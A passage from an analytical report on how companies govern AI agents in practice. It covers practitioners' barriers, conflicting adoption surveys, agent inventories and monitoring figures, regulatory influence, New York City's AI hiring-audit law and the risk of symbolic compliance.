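The barriers have changed less. More than 120 of the studies report that people doing this work lack the necessary expertise or training. In one, many developers ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding what each measured. More than 120 also report that companies give responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. Teams often have to fit their tests into a product's release schedule, which leaves time only for superficial checks. It is often unclear who should write and update the documentation, and models can change faster than staff can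 describe them. These problems are worse at start-ups, which rarely have dedicated staff.

More than 100 studies report that the available guidance is too abstract for daily work. Suppose an engineer at the online shop learns a week before launch that the refund agent must be "fair and transparent". The engineer has no test to run and no time to design one, so the easiest response is to write a paragraph saying that the agent meets the requirement.

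The review is better evidence about how responsible-AI work happens than about how many companies do it. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and only two ran controlled experiments. People who agree to discuss responsible AI with a researcher probably care about it more than their colleagues do. Only nine studies included participants from Asia. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have published studies of the kind they were reviewing, so they know the field well but are assessing it as insiders.

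The review also stops at August 2025, and most of the studies concern older systems that make predictions, such as credit scores. Short deadlines and poor training probably hold back work on agents as well. Agents may be harder to document because their models, tools and instructions can change separately.

### How many companies use agents

Official statistics count companies that use AI of any kind, and reveal little about agents. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyses about 117,000 responses to a US Census Bureau survey. The British government commissioned a survey that Technopolis Group helped to carry out in early 2025. Surveys of executives, such as those by the insurance broker Gallagher and the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, give much higher figures for AI use. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Atlanta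 Fed's survey with the Census Bureau's.

| Source | Who answered | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonney and colleagues | US businesses of all sizes, about 10% of those asked | Businesses that used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 18% |
| Allen | Senior leaders at US companies | Workers whose employer has adopted AI | 78% |
| Technopolis Group | 3,500 UK businesses | Businesses that use at least one AI technology | 16% |
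| Gallagher | 200 UK business leaders | Businesses that have implemented AI in some form | 50% |

Both American figures could be accurate, because one counts businesses and the other counts workers. Fewer than 1% of American firms have 250 or more employees, but those firms employ 56% of workers and are the most likely to use AI. Allen thinks differences in the samples and in what the surveys count explain most of the gap. But *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that the Census Bureau's result is only 32% when weighted by employment, which leaves 46 percentage points to explain. Executives may know more about their company's use of AI than whoever fills in a government form, or they may feel pressure to say the company uses it.

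The wording of a survey question can affect the results as much as the choice of sample. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". It then began asking about use "in any of its business functions", and the reported rate in manufacturing more than doubled. Surveys of executives often leave respondents to decide what counts as "implementing" AI, so one company may count a customer-service agent while another counts a single employee's use of a chatbot.

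The official figures have since risen. TechInformed reports that just over 21% of American businesses used AI in the second quarter of 2026, and the UK government puts the figure for British firms at 25% in December 2025. Neither figure separates agents from other AI. The British survey in early 2025 found that adopters used agents less than any other type of AI. AI Frontier, a website that collects industry statistics, cites a McKinsey survey of 1,993 people in mid-2025 in which about 10% said their organisation had scaled agents in any given business function. That figure is probably out of date because agents have improved so much since then.

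### From an inventory to a review

To apply a framework to its agents, a company first has to list them, give each one an owner and sort them into risk tiers. The tier determines which tests an agent needs and who must approve its release. After release, staff monitor the agent and periodically review whether its tier, permissions and purpose still make sense. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) proposes much the same steps as a minimum for small and medium-sized companies, and adds a kill switch and separate business and technical owners.

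Each step depends on the ones before it. Suppose someone in the shop's marketing department sets up an agent that emails discount codes to unhappy customers, and tells nobody. The agent has no owner or risk tier, so no rule requires anyone to test it. It may keep sending codes after that employee has left.

Even public bodies with formal reporting duties struggle with the first step, which is to list the AI they use. *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) cites a US Government Accountability Office review that found only five of 20 federal agencies had comprehensive data on each of their AI uses. New York City still lacks a complete inventory of its agencies' AI tools, according to City & State (2026), although the city says it documented a record number in March.

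Figures for companies come mainly from firms that sell control software. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites a vendor's survey in which 82% of organisations had found agents that nobody had approved, and only one in five had a process for retiring agents. The paper calls the survey rough. The 82% figure is also ambiguous because companies find unapproved agents only if they search for them, so a company that has never looked would seem to be doing better than one that looks every month.

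The best available source on who is responsible for governing AI within organisations is a survey that the consulting firm McKinsey ran with Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual report unrelated to the AI Agent Index. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) covers responses from about 500 organisations, collected between December 2025 and January 2026. The information-security team had the main responsibility in 21% of them, risk and compliance teams in 19%, and staff in roles created for AI governance in 17%. Nobody was in charge in 5%, down from 9% a year earlier.

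These results probably overstate how well companies in general are doing. McKinsey surveyed people with responsibility for, or expertise in, AI governance, risk or investment, so a company without such people could hardly take part. The survey also left out China.

Organisations with the clearest ownership of responsible AI rated their practices at 2.6 on a four-level scale, compared with 1.8 for those without clear ownership. Appointing an owner may improve the other practices, but well-run companies may simply be more likely to appoint an owner and to have good practices. If the lower-scoring group is the 5% with nobody in charge, it contains only about 25 organisations.

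**Risk tiers and tests.** In the same survey, 44% of respondents considered autonomous or unintended actions by AI a relevant risk, but only 29% said their organisation was actively reducing it. About 30% rated their controls on agents at or above level three, which means that all necessary practices are in place. In a survey of 310 American business leaders by the accounting and consulting firm PwC (2025), 61% placed their company in one of the top two stages of responsible AI. The two results don't contradict each other, because PwC asked about responsible AI as a whole and used different stages. Respondents in both surveys graded their own companies, and the open-source projects in the previous section suggest that an outsider who checked the companies' tests would often give a lower grade.

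*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) cites a survey in which 14.4% of respondents reported that agents go live with full security and IT approval. That figure is a share of respondents, not of agents, so it doesn't show that the overwhelming majority of agents start work without adequate review, as the paper concludes. For example, a company that fully approved nine of its ten agents might have answered no.

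Waiting for approval can also delay a system that works. *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) describes two projects in a large public school system. One estimates children's body measurements from photographs, and the other looks for early signs of learning difficulties in recordings of children reading aloud. The first team collected data and built an early model within two months, but then needed over six more months to arrange access to additional schools. Reviewers of the second project wanted limits on who could see a child's risk score and a formal process for referring children to specialists. The delays were a drawback, but a risk score can do more harm than good if nobody is available to help the child.

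**Monitoring and review.** *Governing at Machine Speed* reports a survey by the accounting firm EY and a consortium behind AIUC-1, which found that 38% of organisations monitor AI traffic from prompts through tool calls to outputs, and 17% monitor exchanges between agents. EY sells advice on AI, and both it and the company that runs AIUC-1 benefit if companies feel unprepared. The figures may still be accurate, but readers need to see the survey's questions and sample before relying on them.

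Policies are much more common than working controls. Stanford HAI reports that the share of organisations without a responsible-AI policy fell from 24% to 11% in a year. The figure comes from a question that asked about the effects of such policies and included "have not implemented" as an answer. The figure doesn't show what the policies contain or whether they mention agents. The samples also differed between the two rounds. McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey* reports more than 750 respondents for the earlier one.

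When asked about the main obstacles to responsible AI, 59% of survey respondents named gaps in knowledge and training, 48% a shortage of money or other resources, and 14% a lack of executive support. Training was also a leading problem in the 161 studies, which used different methods and mostly different people, so this finding is fairly secure. Interviewees complained more about their leaders than survey respondents did, perhaps because many respondents make investment decisions themselves. When asked about using agents at full scale, 62% of survey respondents named security and risk as an obstacle. The AI Company Data Initiative's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026), which covers almost 3,000 companies, also finds that many are experimenting with AI faster than they are formalising accountability, skills and oversight.

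### What moves companies to act

The evidence of influence is strongest for law. In the McKinsey survey, 60% of organisations said that the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, influenced their decisions on responsible AI. The EU's AI Act influenced 43%, ISO/IEC 42001 36% and NIST's risk framework 33%. Only 12% named no such influence, down from 17%. Influence is a much weaker claim than adoption, because a company that copied only two ideas from NIST's framework could still say the framework influenced it.

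In interviews, Deng and colleagues found that employees often cite legal risk to persuade managers to pay for staff and tests, and that some companies start preparing before a law takes effect. Privacy came first in all four reviewed studies that asked practitioners to rank concerns such as privacy, fairness and safety. It is also the concern with the most established laws. European participants often traced their awareness of privacy to the GDPR, although practitioners might have cared about it without such laws.

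Customers can have a more immediate effect. In two of the reviewed studies, work on explaining an AI system's decisions gained support once customers asked for it. Leading companies have also begun to include responsible-AI criteria in their purchasing, which could push suppliers to run tests they would otherwise skip. However, researchers have rarely studied procurement staff, so there is little evidence on whether suppliers change their agents or only fill in questionnaires.

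The evidence for insurance is weaker still. Recamara's *UK businesses bullish on AI* reports Gallagher's survey finding that British companies' governance and insurance cover lag behind their use of AI. The survey does not show that any insurer has changed how a company builds or tests an agent.

Incidents attract attention, but companies may respond only to the most recent failure. In early studies, developers often tested for bias after public criticism, and one organisation told its staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities". Survey estimates of how common incidents are vary widely. In the McKinsey survey, 8% of organisations reported one. In the EY survey, 64% of companies with revenue above $1 billion reported losing more than $1 million through AI failures in 2025. The EY figure covers only very large companies and counts financial losses, whereas Stanford HAI defines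 an incident by harm to people, property, rights or infrastructure.

Small numbers also make the trend hard to interpret. Among organisations with incidents, the share that called their own response excellent fell from 28% to 18%. But that group was only about 40 organisations (8% of 500), so the 18% represents about seven.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 offers a rare chance to compare what the law requires with what companies did. It covers software that scores or screens candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

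The law applies only if the tool "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the department's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a person. An employer whose recruiters consider the score alongside an interview can therefore decide that the law does not apply.

Few employers published audit results or notices to candidates. In September 2023, Fleischer-Black could find only five companies' audit results (*NYC AI Audit Law*). *Null Compliance* (2024) then examined 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. An employer without a published audit might be ignoring the law, but it might also not use such software, or have decided that its software was exempt. Outsiders can't tell which, and the study's title refers to this problem.

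The state's comptroller later audited the enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one breach, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential breaches among the same 32. The department relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. Its reviewers also did not use their own workbook or consult the city's technology office.

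The 17 are potential breaches, and one company could account for several. Even so, the gap shows how much an official compliance rate can depend on who does the inspecting. By the department's figures, nearly all of these companies would appear to have complied. Reviewing published audits also could not identify employers that had wrongly decided they were exempt. The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of the tools.

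Most of the New York employers studied did not produce the paperwork such laws call for. Even critics of these laws often expect companies to produce it, though without changing their behaviour. The maximum penalty of $1,500 per violation per day could have been a serious threat, but the department seldom found a violation, so employers had little reason to fear it.

### Paperwork or real capacity?

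Deng and colleagues warn of "symbolic compliance", in which an organisation sets up committees, documents and reviews that satisfy a regulator but barely change its practices. They draw on work by the legal scholar Lauren Edelman, who found that American employers responded to anti-discrimination law by creating human-resources procedures. Courts came to treat these procedures as evidence of good faith even where employers' practices had not changed. Ari Waldman later observed the same pattern in privacy law.

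AI laws such as the one in Texas, which rewards substantial compliance with a recognised framework, could lead courts to give companies credit merely for well-kept files. In several of the reviewed studies, practitioners also feared that their own work was becoming a box-ticking exercise, usually because they had too little time to do more.

The same research also suggests that formal duties can build real capacity. Companies hired specialists, set up internal reviews and trained staff partly because they faced or expected regulation. In German companies, legal duties were among the reasons teams wrote down requirements for explaining their models' decisions. A specialist who starts out filling in forms may later know enough to notice a dangerous design that the company would otherwise miss.

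There is reasonably good evidence that duties create jobs and procedures. Much less is known about whether these make products safer, because most of the studies recorded what practitioners said and few compared systems before and after a change. The two views are also compatible. Early studies of finance, healthcare and recruitment found that companies often formally required fairness testing but rarely gave anyone the expertise or support to do it. The same duty might have built real capacity in those companies if managers had also paid for training.

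Regulators could therefore ask how a required document affected a decision. Deng and colleagues recommend that companies justify their trade-offs and show how they acted on the risks they identified. A regulator would learn little if the shop's file contained only a signed approval for every agent. A record that the risk manager rejected a $500 refund limit after a failed test and approved $100 instead would be much better evidence that the review had worked.
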